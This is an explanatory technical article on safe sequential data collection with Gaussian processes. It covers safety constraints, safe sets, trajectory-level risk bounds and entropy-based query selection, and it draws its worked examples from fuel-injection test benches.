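# Safe sequential data collection with Gaussian processes: constrained queries, safe sets and the SafeOpt family

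## The problem and the Gaussian process model behind it

Safe sequential data collection means learning how a physical system behaves by measuring it one setting at a time, when some settings would do harm and nobody knows beforehand exactly which. The usual method models the system with Gaussian processes (GPs), which are probability distributions over functions that give a predicted value and a standard deviation at every setting. Each measurement changes these predictions and therefore which settings look safe to try next. Researchers have used this method to calibrate engines, tune quadcopter controllers and adjust deep brain stimulation.

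On a test bench for a fuel-injection system, an operator controls an actuation signal and the engine speed, and measures the rail pressure, which determines how much fuel leaves the outlets. In *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024) set out to learn a model that predicts this pressure from the controls. Some combinations of signal and speed raise the pressure enough to damage the equipment, so they set a ceiling of 18 megapascals, roughly 180 times atmospheric pressure. Nobody knows beforehand which combinations stay under this ceiling, because the measurements are needed to learn how the controls affect the pressure. Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024) use a similar engine as their example for the same reason in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*.

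The settings at one moment also affect the readings at the next, and *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes how strong this effect is. To account for it, Zimmer's group gave their model seven inputs instead of two: four recent engine speeds and three recent actuation values. Classical experimental design plans every measurement in advance, but Zimmer and colleagues point out that doing so for such a system would be a very large optimisation problem. They also point out a more serious problem for safety, which is that a fixed plan cannot use the safety readings that arrive during the experiment.

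### The problem and the loop

Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, state the task in a general form. An input x is a list of D numbers, each between 0 and 1 after rescaling. There are two unknown functions: f(x), the quantity to learn, and the safety function q(x), which must stay at or above zero. A measurement at x returns a noisy reading of each,

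y = f(x) + ε and z = q(x) + ε_q,

where ε and ε_q are random errors. The experimenter starts with a small seed set of inputs known to be safe, together with their readings, and has a budget of T further queries. The aim is to pick x_1, …, x_T so that, with high probability, every safety reading is at least zero, and so that the y readings together give a good model of f.

The threshold can be set at zero without loss of generality, since any other limit can be subtracted from the safety function. For the injection system, Zimmer's group computed the safety reading from the pressure ψ as z = 1 − exp((ψ − 18)/λ). This is close to 1 when the pressure is far below the ceiling, 0 at 18 megapascals, and falls more and more steeply above that. The constant λ sets how early z starts to fall as the pressure rises. Here f and q come from the same pressure sensor. In the original setting of SafeOpt,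 the best-known safe optimisation algorithm, they are the same function, which the user wants to maximise without ever querying a point where it is below a threshold h.

Most methods in this field run the same loop:

1. Fit one GP to the y readings and another to the z readings.
2. Use the safety model to find the inputs whose probability of being safe is at least 1 − α. The safety tolerance α is the largest accepted probability that a single query is unsafe, and the inputs that pass make up the safe set.
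3. Within the safe set, choose the input with the highest acquisition function a(x), a score for how useful a measurement at x is likely to be.
4. Measure there and record both readings.
5. Add the readings to the data and start again, until the budget runs out.

In practice steps 2 and 3 are often combined into a single constrained optimisation, which maximises a(x) subject to p(z(x) ≥ 0 | data) ≥ 1 − α. The safe set is only the current model's estimate, so it can leave out harmless inputs and let in harmful ones. On the injection system, the loop began with 25 short trajectories around an operating point that an expert had picked as safe, and then planned 250 more. A monitor on the physical system interrupts any run that exceeds the pressure limit, and that run counts as unsafe. Not every application has this kind of backup to the model.

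### Gaussian processes from scratch

A GP extends the normal distribution from single numbers to whole functions. Before any measurement, it assigns the function's values at two inputs, q(x) and q(x′), a joint normal distribution in which they are correlated, so learning one shifts the prediction for the other. The same applies to any finite set of inputs. A GP is fully specified by a prior mean, which most authors set to zero after rescaling the data, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between q(x) and q(x′). The standard textbook is *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), which is free online.

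Both Li's and Tebbe's groups use the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = v exp(−½ Σ_d ((x_d − x′_d)/ℓ_d)²),

where the sum runs over the D input dimensions. The amplitude v is the variance of the function's values before any data arrive. The lengthscale ℓ_d says how far one must move along dimension d before the function's value becomes largely unrelated to what it was. At a distance of one lengthscale the correlation is 0.61, at two it is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01. The squared exponential kernel describes very smooth functions; the Matérn family, the other common choice, allows rougher ones.

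Now suppose one safety reading z_1 has come in at x_1, with noise of variance s². The rules for normal distributions give, at any other input x,

mean = k(x_1, x) z_1 / (v + s²) and variance = v − k(x_1, x)² / (v + s²).

A safe measurement is strong evidence of safety only at nearby points. Suppose v = 1, s² = 0.01 and z_1 = 2, a clearly safe reading. A tenth of a lengthscale away, the prediction is 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the function is almost certainly positive there. At one lengthscale, the prediction is 1.20 with a standard deviation of 0.80, so zero lies within two standard deviations. At three lengthscales, it is 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1.00, so the reading gives us almost no information about the function there.

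With n measurements the formulas keep the same shape, with matrices in place of single numbers:

μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ Z

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ c(x)

μ(x) is the posterior mean and σ(x) the posterior standard deviation, where "posterior" means after the data. Z is the column of the n readings. K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between every pair of measured inputs, and c(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each measured input. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere; ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse. Including the noise variance s² means that no reading is taken as exact. These formulas describe q itself, but the next reading will also carry fresh noise, so its variance is σ²(x) + s². The GP for f uses the same formulas, with the y readings in Z and its own kernel settings.

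The formula for σ²(x) does not contain Z, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values. This is convenient for planning, but it also means that a surprising reading does not widen the error bars unless someone revises the kernel.

### Where the kernel's settings come from

The amplitude, lengthscales and noise variance are the model's hyperparameters, and for a new system nobody knows them. The standard approach is to choose the values under which the readings already in hand would have been most probable. For a zero-mean GP, with A = K + s²I, this means maximising

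log p(Z) = −½ Zᵀ A⁻¹ Z − ½ log det A − (n/2) log 2π.

The term containing Z is close to zero when the readings look unsurprising under the kernel. The determinant term penalizes kernels so flexible that almost any readings would look unsurprising. Maximum likelihood balances the two terms. Zimmer's group repeated the fit after every trajectory, which takes a lot of computation because the work grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

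The lengthscale is the setting to worry about for safety. In the earlier example with a single reading of 2, doubling the lengthscale raises the prediction at one input from 1.20 to 1.75 and lowers its standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.48. The two-standard-deviation band there used to include zero and now lies well above it. An input that looked doubtful now looks safe, although the engine hasn't changed and no new measurement has been taken.

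Early in a run there is little data to prevent this kind of error. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) warn that maximum likelihood can give poor estimates from few observations, including values that contradict engineering knowledge, such as an unrealistically small noise level. They recommend putting a prior distribution on the hyperparameters and maximising the posterior instead, which keeps the values within a realistic range without fixing them. Measuring one setting repeatedly before the run starts gives a direct estimate of the noise level. Many groups doing safe optimisation fix the hyperparameters in advance, but Stenger and colleagues remark that it is not always clear how to know them for a truly unknown function.

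### Why a seed and a smoothness assumption are unavoidable

If q could be any function, a thousand safe readings would still be compatible with q dipping below zero at any unmeasured input, however close to the measured ones. No unmeasured input could ever enter the safe set, and the loop would keep re-measuring the seed until the budget ran out. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) treat the need for some restriction on the function as obvious. The literature mostly uses one of three restrictions.

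A GP prior is the restriction already described: treat q as a random draw from a GP whose kernel makes nearby values similar.

Lipschitz continuity is simpler and needs no probabilities. A function q is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if |q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all inputs x and x′, where d is the distance between them. L bounds how fast the function can change. Suppose an engineer knows that the rail pressure never changes by more than 2 megapascals per 100 revolutions per minute when the other settings are fixed. If an exact reading gives 15 megapascals and the ceiling is 18, every speed within 150 revolutions per minute of the measured one is certainly safe at those settings. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) lists this kind of reasoning as one of the two main ways algorithms assess whether an input is safe. The other is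 to use classifiers that predict a safe or unsafe label.

The third restriction bounds a function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Every kernel has such a space, whose simplest members are sums of kernel-shaped bumps, Σ_i w_i k(x_i, ·), with centres x_i and weights w_i. The rest are limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j), which roughly measures how hard it is to build the function from bumps of that shape. With v = 1, a function that falls from +1 to −1 over one lengthscale has a norm of at least 2.3, and one that makes the same fall over a tenth of a lengthscale has a norm of at least 20. An upper limit B on the norm therefore rules out functions that are too tall or too jagged for the kernel. Unlike L, B is meaningful only for a given kernel, because the same function has a different norm if the lengthscale changes. An engineer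 may well have a feel for how fast pressure can rise with speed, but hardly anyone has one for an RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues regard the need to know a bound on this norm as a central obstacle to using these algorithms on real systems.

Smoothness alone doesn't identify a safe input to start from. Under a zero-mean GP with no data, every input is as likely to be unsafe as safe, so the safe set is empty for any tolerance below 50%. A Lipschitz constant doesn't help either without a known value to measure from. As a way round this, Li and colleagues mention choosing a prior mean that is positive in the middle of the input range and negative towards its edges, but this assumes that the middle is safe, which is itself seed knowledge. The seed data must be informative as well as safe. The safety theorem of Zimmer and colleagues assumes that the initial trajectories already allow the GP to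 quantify its uncertainty about q correctly, which a handful of nearly identical readings is unlikely to do.

The probabilistic version must also tolerate some risk, because a normal distribution never gives an unsafe value a probability of exactly zero. Zimmer's group note that requiring 100% safety would keep the algorithm inside its initial area. With a known Lipschitz constant and bounded noise, the algorithm can move beyond that area and be certain of staying safe, provided the constant is right.

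### Safe learning, safe optimisation and constrained optimisation

Suppose an engineer wants an accurate model of an injection system's rail pressure over the whole safe operating range, to use in simulations. This is a safe active learning problem. A natural acquisition function is the standard deviation σ(x) of the model for f, which places each measurement at the safe input where the model is most uncertain. A colleague who wants only the setting with the lowest fuel consumption has a safe Bayesian optimisation problem, and improving accuracy in regions that clearly cannot contain the best setting is wasted effort. Both engineers work on the physical rig, and every query has to be safe.

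The third engineer is looking for the same best setting in a computer simulation, where a rail that bursts wastes some computing time. The setting he finally recommends must respect the pressure limit, but the ones he tries along the way need not. This is ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation, which is easy to mistake for the safe kind because the mathematics looks so similar. According to Kim and colleagues, violating a feasibility constraint has no serious consequences, while violating a safety constraint can break the equipment or kill someone. They also describe cases in between, where the experimenter is allowed a fixed number of failures before the search must stop.

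Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, developed a much-used method for the constrained kind. Their running example is a company that wants a low-calorie cookie which at least 95% of tasters still like. They score each candidate recipe as

a(x) = EI(x) × Pr(x satisfies the constraint).

The expected improvement (EI) is the average amount by which a measurement at x would beat the best acceptable result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. With several constraints, EI is multiplied by the probability of satisfying each one, assuming the constraints are independent.

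Suppose candidate A has an expected improvement of 10 and a 20% chance of satisfying the constraint, so it scores 2. Candidate B has an expected improvement of 1 and a 95% chance, so it scores 0.95. The method tries A, which has an 80% chance of violating the constraint. This is the right choice for cookies. A recipe that people dislike brings no improvement, so the product is exactly the improvement one should expect, and the worst outcome is a disappointing taste test. But the formula adds no penalty for a violation, so a large enough expected improvement can always make up for a low probability of satisfying the constraint.

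Gelbart and colleagues require a minimum confidence that the constraint holds for the final answer, but not for each query. Until some input reaches that confidence, their method ignores the objective and tries the input most likely to be feasible, however low that probability is. Their experiments could tolerate violations. On a two-dimensional test function, the search made 50 evaluations, some of which violated the constraint, and ended at a feasible point with a value of 0.48, compared with the true minimum of 0.40. When they tuned a neural network, a violation meant that the training diverged and the run was wasted.

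They also recognised constraints that are known in advance. Where chemists know that certain mixtures explode, they would have the user supply this as a rule, rather than find the boundary by "trial and error explosions". *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) still recommends a similar approach, excluding unsafe temperatures and instrument limits from the search beforehand and downweighting candidates that may fail in more ordinary ways, such as a film that does not stick. This is sound advice when the dangerous inputs are known, but it does not cover the injection system, where the boundary of the dangerous region is unknown.

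In that case, a candidate must meet a minimum probability of being safe. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) was an early example of this approach, using a GP classifier to separate safe from unsafe regions and an upper bound on the probability of failure. With a tolerance of 5%, candidate A is excluded however large its expected improvement, while candidate B just qualifies because its probability of being safe is exactly 95%.

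## The safety constraint on a single query

A rule such as "at least 95% likely to be safe" is easy to apply with a GP, because the model gives the probability in closed form. As before, the next safety reading at x has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) + s². Write σ_z(x) for the square root of that variance. The constraint on a query is

p(z(x) ≥ 0 | data) ≥ 1 − α.

Subtracting the mean from the reading and dividing by σ_z(x) leaves a standard normal variable, so the left-hand side equals Φ(μ(x)/σ_z(x)), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. This probability is at least 1 − α exactly when μ(x)/σ_z(x) is at least the normal quantile ν = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). Multiplying by σ_z(x) gives the form that most programs use:

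μ(x) − ν σ_z(x) ≥ 0.

The predicted mean must lie at least ν standard deviations above the threshold. For a tolerance of α = 0.05, ν is 1.645; for 0.01 it is 2.326, and for 0.001 it is 3.090. A margin of two standard deviations corresponds to a 0.977 probability of safety. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* uses this margin but defines α as the required probability of safety, so its α is 0.977 instead of 0.023.

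Stricter tolerances keep queries closer to the data. In the earlier example with a single reading of 2, the constraint at α = 0.05 admits inputs up to 0.94 lengthscales away. The limit falls to 0.73 at α = 0.01 and 0.57 at α = 0.001. At α = 0.5 the quantile is zero, so the constraint doesn't depend on uncertainty and admits every input with a predicted mean of at least zero.

### The reading or the function behind it

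The constraint above is about the noisy reading z, which is how Li and colleagues state it. Other authors apply it to the underlying safety function q. The only change in the formula is that the noise variance drops out:

μ(x) − ν σ(x) ≥ 0.

The two versions nearly agree far from the data, where σ(x) is much larger than s. They can disagree near inputs that have been measured many times. Suppose q has a predicted mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability that q is negative is only 0.6%, so the input passes at α = 0.05. But the probability of a negative reading is 31%, so the same input fails if the constraint applies to z.

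The right version depends on where the noise comes from. If the pressure sensor is imprecise, the pipe is still under the true pressure, and a negative reading does no damage by itself. If the pressure really fluctuates from one run to the next, the fluctuation can burst the pipe, so the margin must include it. For any tolerance below 50%, the version with z is more cautious.

### One query and a whole run

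The constraint limits the risk of each query separately. If each of 100 queries has a violation probability of exactly α = 0.05, the expected number of violations is five. If the violations are also independent, the chance of having none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Zimmer and colleagues limit the risk of the whole run with the union bound, by which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of N queries is unsafe with probability at most α, the run contains a violation with probability at most Nα. Setting α = δ/N therefore keeps this probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05 and 100 queries, α is 0.0005, and the margin grows from 1.645 standard deviations (at α = 0.05) to 3.29.

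The increase in standard deviations is tolerable, and the number required rises slowly with the number of queries, reaching 3.89 for 1,000. The correction has a larger effect on the size of the region that passes the constraint. In the example with a single reading, correcting for 100 queries reduces the distance within which queries pass from 0.94 lengthscales to 0.54. With seven inputs, as many as the injection-system model has, the region that passes around the reading loses about 98% of its volume.

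Zimmer's group call the theorem a rule of thumb for choosing α. In their experiment on the injection system, limiting the risk to 5% over all 250 trajectories would have required α = 0.0002, but they used a value of at least 0.5. At that value the theorem's limit on the failure probability is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, and the pressure monitor provided the protection. Schreiter (2020), in *Data-efficient and safe learning with Gaussian processes*, also derived an upper limit on the failure probability, for both static measurements and changing signals.

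The union bound holds even though each query depends on the readings before it, because it doesn't require the queries to be independent. But every probability in the sum must be correct. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning* warns that the 0.977 applies to a point drawn independently at random, whereas in active learning an acquisition function picks the points, and these may be unsafe more often.

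If q were a random draw from a GP with a known kernel, the choice of query would do no harm, because the model's probability of safety already accounts for all the data behind that choice. On a real system the kernel is an approximation, so this probability can be right on average over the safe set but too high at the inputs the acquisition function selects. If 2% of the safe set is in fact unsafe, a random query lands in the unsafe part 2% of the time. But that part probably lies near the edge of the safe set, far from any data, and an acquisition function that favours uncertain inputs queries there repeatedly. In the experiments on time-varying systems the effect was mild, since more than 95% of the queries were safe in every case, against a target of 97.7%.

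The share of unsafe queries can be far higher than the constraint should allow. Schillinger (2019), in *Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments*, applied the constraint to a simulated fuel system with a required safety of 99%, collecting 25 measurements per run and averaging over 10 runs. When he fitted the kernel's settings to 5 initial points from a small safe area, an average of 14.7 of the remaining 20 queries were unsafe, where the constraint should have allowed 0.2. With 12 initial points the average fell to 1.2, and with 20 it fell to 0.1, although that left only 5 queries for exploring.

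Schillinger traces the failures to the lengthscale, which the fit often overestimates when there are few data. He therefore started with a lengthscale of a quarter of the input range, did not let the fit raise it for the first 10 samples, and capped it at half the range until the 20th. This reduced the average to 0.8 unsafe queries without any initial points. In two runs on a test vehicle, the same procedure made one unsafe query in total. The nominal 99% was therefore close to the actual proportion of safe queries only when the lengthscale was restricted.

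### Several limits at once

Real equipment usually has more than one limit, for instance on pressure, exhaust temperature and turbocharger speed. The direct approach is to model each limit with its own safety function and GP, and to require a query to satisfy every constraint. By the union bound, two constraints at α = 0.05 allow up to a 10% chance that a query violates at least one of them. With J constraints, a tolerance of α/J for each keeps the chance of any violation to at most α. If the GPs are independent, the experimenter can instead multiply the probabilities of safety and require the product to be at least 1 − α, which is slightly less strict.

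Before any modelling, Schillinger rescales each monitored quantity so that it is 1 at its lowest expected value and 0 at its limit, then takes the minimum as a single safety signal. For example, if the pressure is 15 megapascals on a scale from 0 to 25, and a temperature is 90 degrees on a scale from 20 to 100, the rescaled values are 0.4 and 0.125, so the safety reading is 0.125. One GP then replaces several, which saves computation, but the minimum discards the pressure reading. The minimum also has a kink wherever a different limit becomes the critical one, which is a problem because smooth kernels fit kinks badly.

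The rescaling affects how close to the safety boundary the loop explores. If the signal crosses zero steeply, the constraint admits inputs very close to the boundary, where a small model error can lead to a large violation. Queries stay further away until more data arrive if the signal approaches zero gradually. Schillinger notes that experimenters can't really exploit this in practice, because they have to fix the scale before anyone knows the shape of the safety function.

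### Safety signals that are partly yes or no

Some systems do not return a measurement at every setting. An engine may tolerate a temperature slightly above its limit long enough for the reading to settle. If the temperature is far too high, the operator has to abort and learns only that the setting was unsafe. Information can also be missing at safe settings. Engines sometimes burn extra fuel to protect their components from heat, and an exhaust sensor measures how much. When no extra fuel is burned, the setting is safe, but the sensor does not show how close the setting is to being unsafe.

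Schreiter et al. designed their GP classifier for this mixture. A single unknown function g is positive at safe inputs and negative at unsafe ones. Where the system returns a number, the model treats it as g plus noise, as in ordinary GP regression. Where it returns a label, the label gives only the sign of g. Labels are not normally distributed, so the posterior formulas no longer apply exactly. The standard remedy is the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable values of g and fits a normal distribution around them. This again gives a mean and a standard deviation at every input, so the constraint keeps its form, μ_g(x) − ν σ_g(x) ≥ 0.

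Schillinger found two weaknesses when he used this classifier. First, the usual method of fitting the kernel's hyperparameters fails as long as all the labels belong to one class, which is common early on, when a careful experimenter has tried only safe inputs. Second, an unsafe label has surprisingly little influence. The value of g may be only just below zero at that point, so an input right beside it can still pass the safety constraint. The failed measurement also gives the other GP no information about f, so the acquisition function still selects the same place. In an artificial example, the algorithm made five unsafe queries at almost the same point before it found a safe one.

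For tuning a controller, he replaced the classifier with ordinary GP regression and entered a fixed reading of −0.1 for every unsafe label. This substitution is crude because the invented reading does not have normally distributed noise, but it makes the formulas exact again and worked well in his tests. A more negative reading makes the exploration more cautious.

### When the query is a whole trajectory

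On the injection system a query is a ramp from the current operating point to a new one, and the pressure has to stay below the ceiling all the way. Zimmer's group represent each ramp by m = 5 points and require

p(z_1 ≥ 0, …, z_m ≥ 0 | data) > 1 − α.

The probability that the whole ramp is safe depends on how strongly the values at its five points are correlated, so checking each point separately is not enough. If each point is safe with probability 99%, the whole ramp is safe with probability between 95% and 99%. The GP gives the correlations, but the probability that several correlated normal variables are all positive has no general closed form.

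The usual method is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing many random paths from the posterior at the m points and computing the share that drops below zero. Glass, Ensinger and Zimmer (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations*, do this for systems where the experimenter chooses only the starting state and the system then evolves on its own. They draw possible laws of motion from a GP and follow each one forward in time. A starting state passes if enough of the resulting paths keep every state variable between its lower and upper limits at every time step, so this one probability covers several constraints and the whole trajectory. In their oscillator experiment, both variables had to stay between −4 and 4 for three units of time. They suggest setting the required probability according to how much harm a violation would do, with a lower one where it would only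 waste time.

Counting requires many samples when α is small. If the true probability of an unsafe path is 0.001, then 1,000 samples contain one such path on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. Estimating the probability to within about 10% of its value takes around 100,000 samples. The optimiser has to repeat this for every candidate trajectory it considers, while the engine sits idle.

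Not every candidate needs that many samples. If half of the first 100 sampled paths are unsafe, the trajectory is clearly unacceptable. Tebbe and colleagues therefore start with 100 samples, double the number each round, and stop as soon as a confidence interval for the unsafe probability lies entirely on one side of α. The rounds share a total error probability ε, so repeated checking does not increase the chance of a wrong decision. If the sampling budget runs out first, the trajectory counts as unsafe. Accepting a trajectory is still slow. With α = 0.001 and ε = 1%, their formula requires 25,600 samples even when none are unsafe.

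### A bound from the median

Tebbe's group avoid this problem by estimating a quantity in the middle of the distribution, where samples are plentiful, and extrapolating to the tail with the normal distribution. Let Z_t be the safety function at time t on the trajectory, with posterior mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t. The method has four steps.

1. Check that μ_t is positive at every moment. If it isn't, the trajectory is unsafe with a probability of at least one half, and the algorithm rejects it.
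2. Replace Z_t by X_t = (μ_t − Z_t)/μ_t. This new process has mean zero everywhere and standard deviation σ_t/μ_t, and X_t reaches 1 exactly when Z_t falls to zero. A mean close to the threshold now shows up as a large standard deviation.
3. Draw sample paths of X_t, record the highest value on each, and estimate the median m̃ of these maxima. Also find σ̃, the largest value of σ_t/μ_t along the trajectory.
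4. Accept the trajectory if 1 − Φ((1 − m̃)/σ̃) is below α.

The last step uses the Borell–TIS inequality, which applies to the maximum of a zero-mean GP. The probability that this maximum exceeds its median by more than u is at most 1 − Φ(u/σ̃), where σ̃ is the largest standard deviation on the path. This bound is the probability that a single zero-mean normal variable with standard deviation σ̃ exceeds u. The trajectory is unsafe when the maximum reaches 1, which is 1 − m̃ above the median, so setting u = 1 − m̃ gives the formula in step 4. For a single-point trajectory, the median is zero and the formula reduces to the constraint μ − νσ ≥ 0 from the start of this section.

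Suppose the mean is at least four standard deviations above zero at every moment, so that σ̃ = 0.25. With 100 sampled paths and ε = 1%, a cautious upper limit for the median is the 62nd smallest of the 100 maxima. If that value is 0.21, the bound is 1 − Φ(0.79/0.25) = 0.0008, and the trajectory passes at α = 0.001. Counting would have needed 25,600 samples instead of 100.

Because the result is an upper bound on the risk, the method sometimes rejects trajectories that are safe enough. Tebbe's group compared the bound with the share of unsafe paths among a million samples in a one-dimensional example. The two were very close, while older versions of the inequality, which use the mean of the maximum or a simpler exponential tail, were much looser. They also built a combined method that accepts a trajectory if either the bound or the sampled share shows it to be safe, and rejects it only on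 the sampled share. All of this requires a GP along the path. The paths of Glass and colleagues come from solving a differential equation and are generally not normally distributed, so the bound does not carry over to them directly.

Two experiments compared the methods for a fixed computing time, with ten runs each. One used Himmelblau's function, a standard test function with two inputs, and counted values below 50 as unsafe. The other used the injection system. These are the averages at α = 0.001, where "area correct" is the share of the input space that the final model classifies correctly as safe or unsafe:

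| Method | Test function: trajectories | Area correct | Unsafe points | Injection system: trajectories | Area correct | Unsafe points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size counting | 10.6 | 44% | 0 | 12.5 | 50% | 1.2 |
| Adaptive counting | 31.4 | 65% | 0 | 94.9 | 56% | 6.1 |
| Median bound | 59.1 | 79% | 0.1 | 131.1 | 61% | 7.8 |
| Combined | 64.6 | 75% | 0.3 | 134.3 | 62% | 10.8 |

More trajectories in the same time gave better models. On the test function, the median bound reduced the typical prediction error from 0.35 to 0.16. On the injection system, the combined method reduced the error only slightly, from 11.7 to 10.9.

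The comparison with fixed-size counting is too favorable to the new methods. To ensure that this baseline met the safety requirement, Tebbe's group gave it 409,600 samples per check on the test function and about 3.3 million on the injection system, regardless of the tolerance. Compared with adaptive counting, which is a fairer baseline, the combined method completed about twice as many trajectories on the test function and about 40% more on the injection system.

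The unsafe points are more troubling. On the test function, the combined method's average of 0.3 comes entirely from one of the ten runs, which had three unsafe points. On the injection system, 134 trajectories at α = 0.001 should include at most about 0.13 unsafe ones on average, but the average run contained 10.8 unsafe points. That is far too many, even if several belonged to the same trajectory. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter, from 0.1 to 0.001, reduced unsafe points per trajectory only from 0.13 to 0.08.

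Fixed-size counting produced unsafe points at a similar rate, so the bound itself is not the cause. Both methods compute the probability that a path is unsafe according to the GP, and Tebbe's theorems guarantee only that this computation is accurate. If the GP's pressure predictions are wrong, computing its tail probabilities more precisely does not make the engine safer, and computing them faster lets the loop run more trajectories based on the same wrong predictions.

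## Choosing the most informative safe query

Usually many inputs satisfy the safety constraint, and the loop queries the one with the highest acquisition value a(x). The constraint depends on the GP for q and a(x) on the GP for f. With a finite list of candidates, a program can compute both for every candidate and pick the one with the highest a(x) among those that satisfy the constraint. Over a continuous range, an optimiser has to search from several starting points, and sometimes it finds no input that satisfies the constraint.

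In safe active learning, the acquisition function should measure how much a reading at x would improve the model of f.

### The entropy rule

The most common choice is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next reading is. For a reading y with probability density p, the entropy H is the average of −log p(y). The GP for f predicts a normal distribution with some mean m and variance V = σ²(x) + s², where σ²(x) is now the variance for f and s² the noise variance of its readings. Then

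log p(y) = −½ log(2πV) − (y − m)²/(2V).

The average of (y − m)² is V, so the last term averages to −½ and

H = ½ log(2πV) + ½ = ½ log(2πeV).

If the noise variance is the same everywhere, H depends on x only through σ²(x) and increases with it, so the safe input with the highest entropy is the one with the largest predictive variance.

Part of what makes a reading unpredictable is noise, which teaches us nothing about f. The information a reading carries about f is its entropy minus the entropy of the noise alone:

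½ log(2πe(σ²(x) + s²)) − ½ log(2πes²) = ½ log(1 + σ²(x)/s²).

This ranks the inputs in the same order as entropy does when the noise is constant, but the order may differ when the noise varies. Suppose input A has a predictive variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, while input B has 0.5 and 0.1. The entropy rule picks A because its total variance is 2, against 0.6 for B. But a reading at A gives 0.35 nats of information about f and one at B gives 0.90, so B is the better choice.

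Schreiter et al. combined the entropy rule with their classifier of safe and unsafe inputs. They had combustion engines and gas turbines in mind, but tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps it upright. The algorithm explored different controller settings. SafeOpt similarly queries where the confidence interval is widest, but only among certain safe inputs.

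### Queries that return several readings

Each query on the injection system is a ramp that returns five readings, so the model predicts a 5 × 5 covariance matrix instead of a single variance. An acquisition function has to turn this matrix into one number. Zimmer and colleagues discuss three options: the determinant, the trace (the sum of the variances) and the largest eigenvalue, which measures the uncertainty in the most uncertain direction.

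They chose the determinant, which ranks ramps by the joint entropy of the five function values. It improves on the trace by accounting for overlap between the values. Suppose a query returns two readings, each with a variance of 1. The trace is 2 however strongly they are correlated. The determinant is 1 if they are independent and 0.19 if their correlation is 0.9, because the second reading mostly repeats the first.

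Each ramp starts where the last one ended, so the algorithm only has to choose an end point, made up of an engine speed and an actuation value. It searches for the end point that gives the largest determinant, considering only ramps that are likely enough to be safe along their whole length.

Zimmer's group set the prior mean of the safety GP to −2 and its standard deviation to 1, so an input far from any data has only a 2.3% probability of being safe. With a prior mean of zero, that probability would be 50%, and the loose tolerance they used on the injection system could have let the algorithm accept some ramps through regions far from any data.

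They compared the determinant rule with choosing ramps at random and running the first one that met the same safety constraint. In five repetitions on a simulated system with two controls, the determinant rule reduced prediction error and mapped the safe region faster, and it had fewer bad runs. It also learned faster than random selection on the injection system. Without the safety constraint, an average of more than 40% of queries on the simulated system were unsafe.

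Zimmer's group also proved that the uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. The argument has three steps.

1. The information that n ramps carry about f equals ½ Σ_i log det(I + Σ_i/s²), where Σ_i is the covariance matrix of the i-th ramp just before the system runs it. Large determinants therefore mean a lot of information.
2. This total cannot exceed γ_n, the most that any n ramps could reveal. For the squared exponential kernel, γ_n grows no faster than (log n)^(d+1), where d is the number of model inputs. The average determinant of the chosen ramps therefore shrinks at least as fast as (log n)^(d+1)/n, up to a constant factor.
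3. The algorithm always takes the ramp with the largest determinant, so the ramps it passes over have smaller ones, and the same limit applies to them.

The third step contained a mistake in the original 2018 version. The algorithm can only choose among ramps that start from its current position, so a ramp that starts elsewhere could have a larger determinant. The corrected theorem covers only ramps that start from the same position, so it no longer implies that the model becomes accurate for every ramp an engineer might want to simulate.

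The rate is also too slow to be useful in practice. With seven inputs, (log n)⁸/n is about 3,500 at n = 250, the number of ramps in the experiment, and it does not fall below 1 until n is around 200 billion. Real runs learn much faster, but an engineer cannot use the theorem to determine how many ramps are enough.

### Several outputs

An engineer may want to model several quantities that are expensive to measure, such as different exhaust gases. Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer (2022), in *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, extended the entropy rule to this case. They model each output as a weighted sum of a few shared hidden functions, each with its own GP. If W_pl is the weight of hidden function l in output p, and k_l is that function's kernel, the covariance between output p at x and output p′ at x′ is

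Σ_l W_pl W_p′l k_l(x, x′).

Measuring one output therefore also improves the predictions for the others. If every query measures all the outputs, the acquisition function is again the determinant of their covariance matrix. If a query can measure only one output, the algorithm chooses the pair of input and output with the largest variance. A separate GP models the safety function.

They compared this with two alternatives under the same kind of safety constraint: the entropy rule with a separate GP for each output, and random safe queries with the joint model. The table gives the number of queries each method needed to reach a fixed prediction error.

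| Test | Joint model, entropy rule | Separate models, entropy rule | Joint model, random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one input and two outputs | 13 | 27 | 31 |
| Simulated, two inputs and four outputs | 44 | 76 | 62 |
| Engine emissions | 7 | 16 | several hundred |

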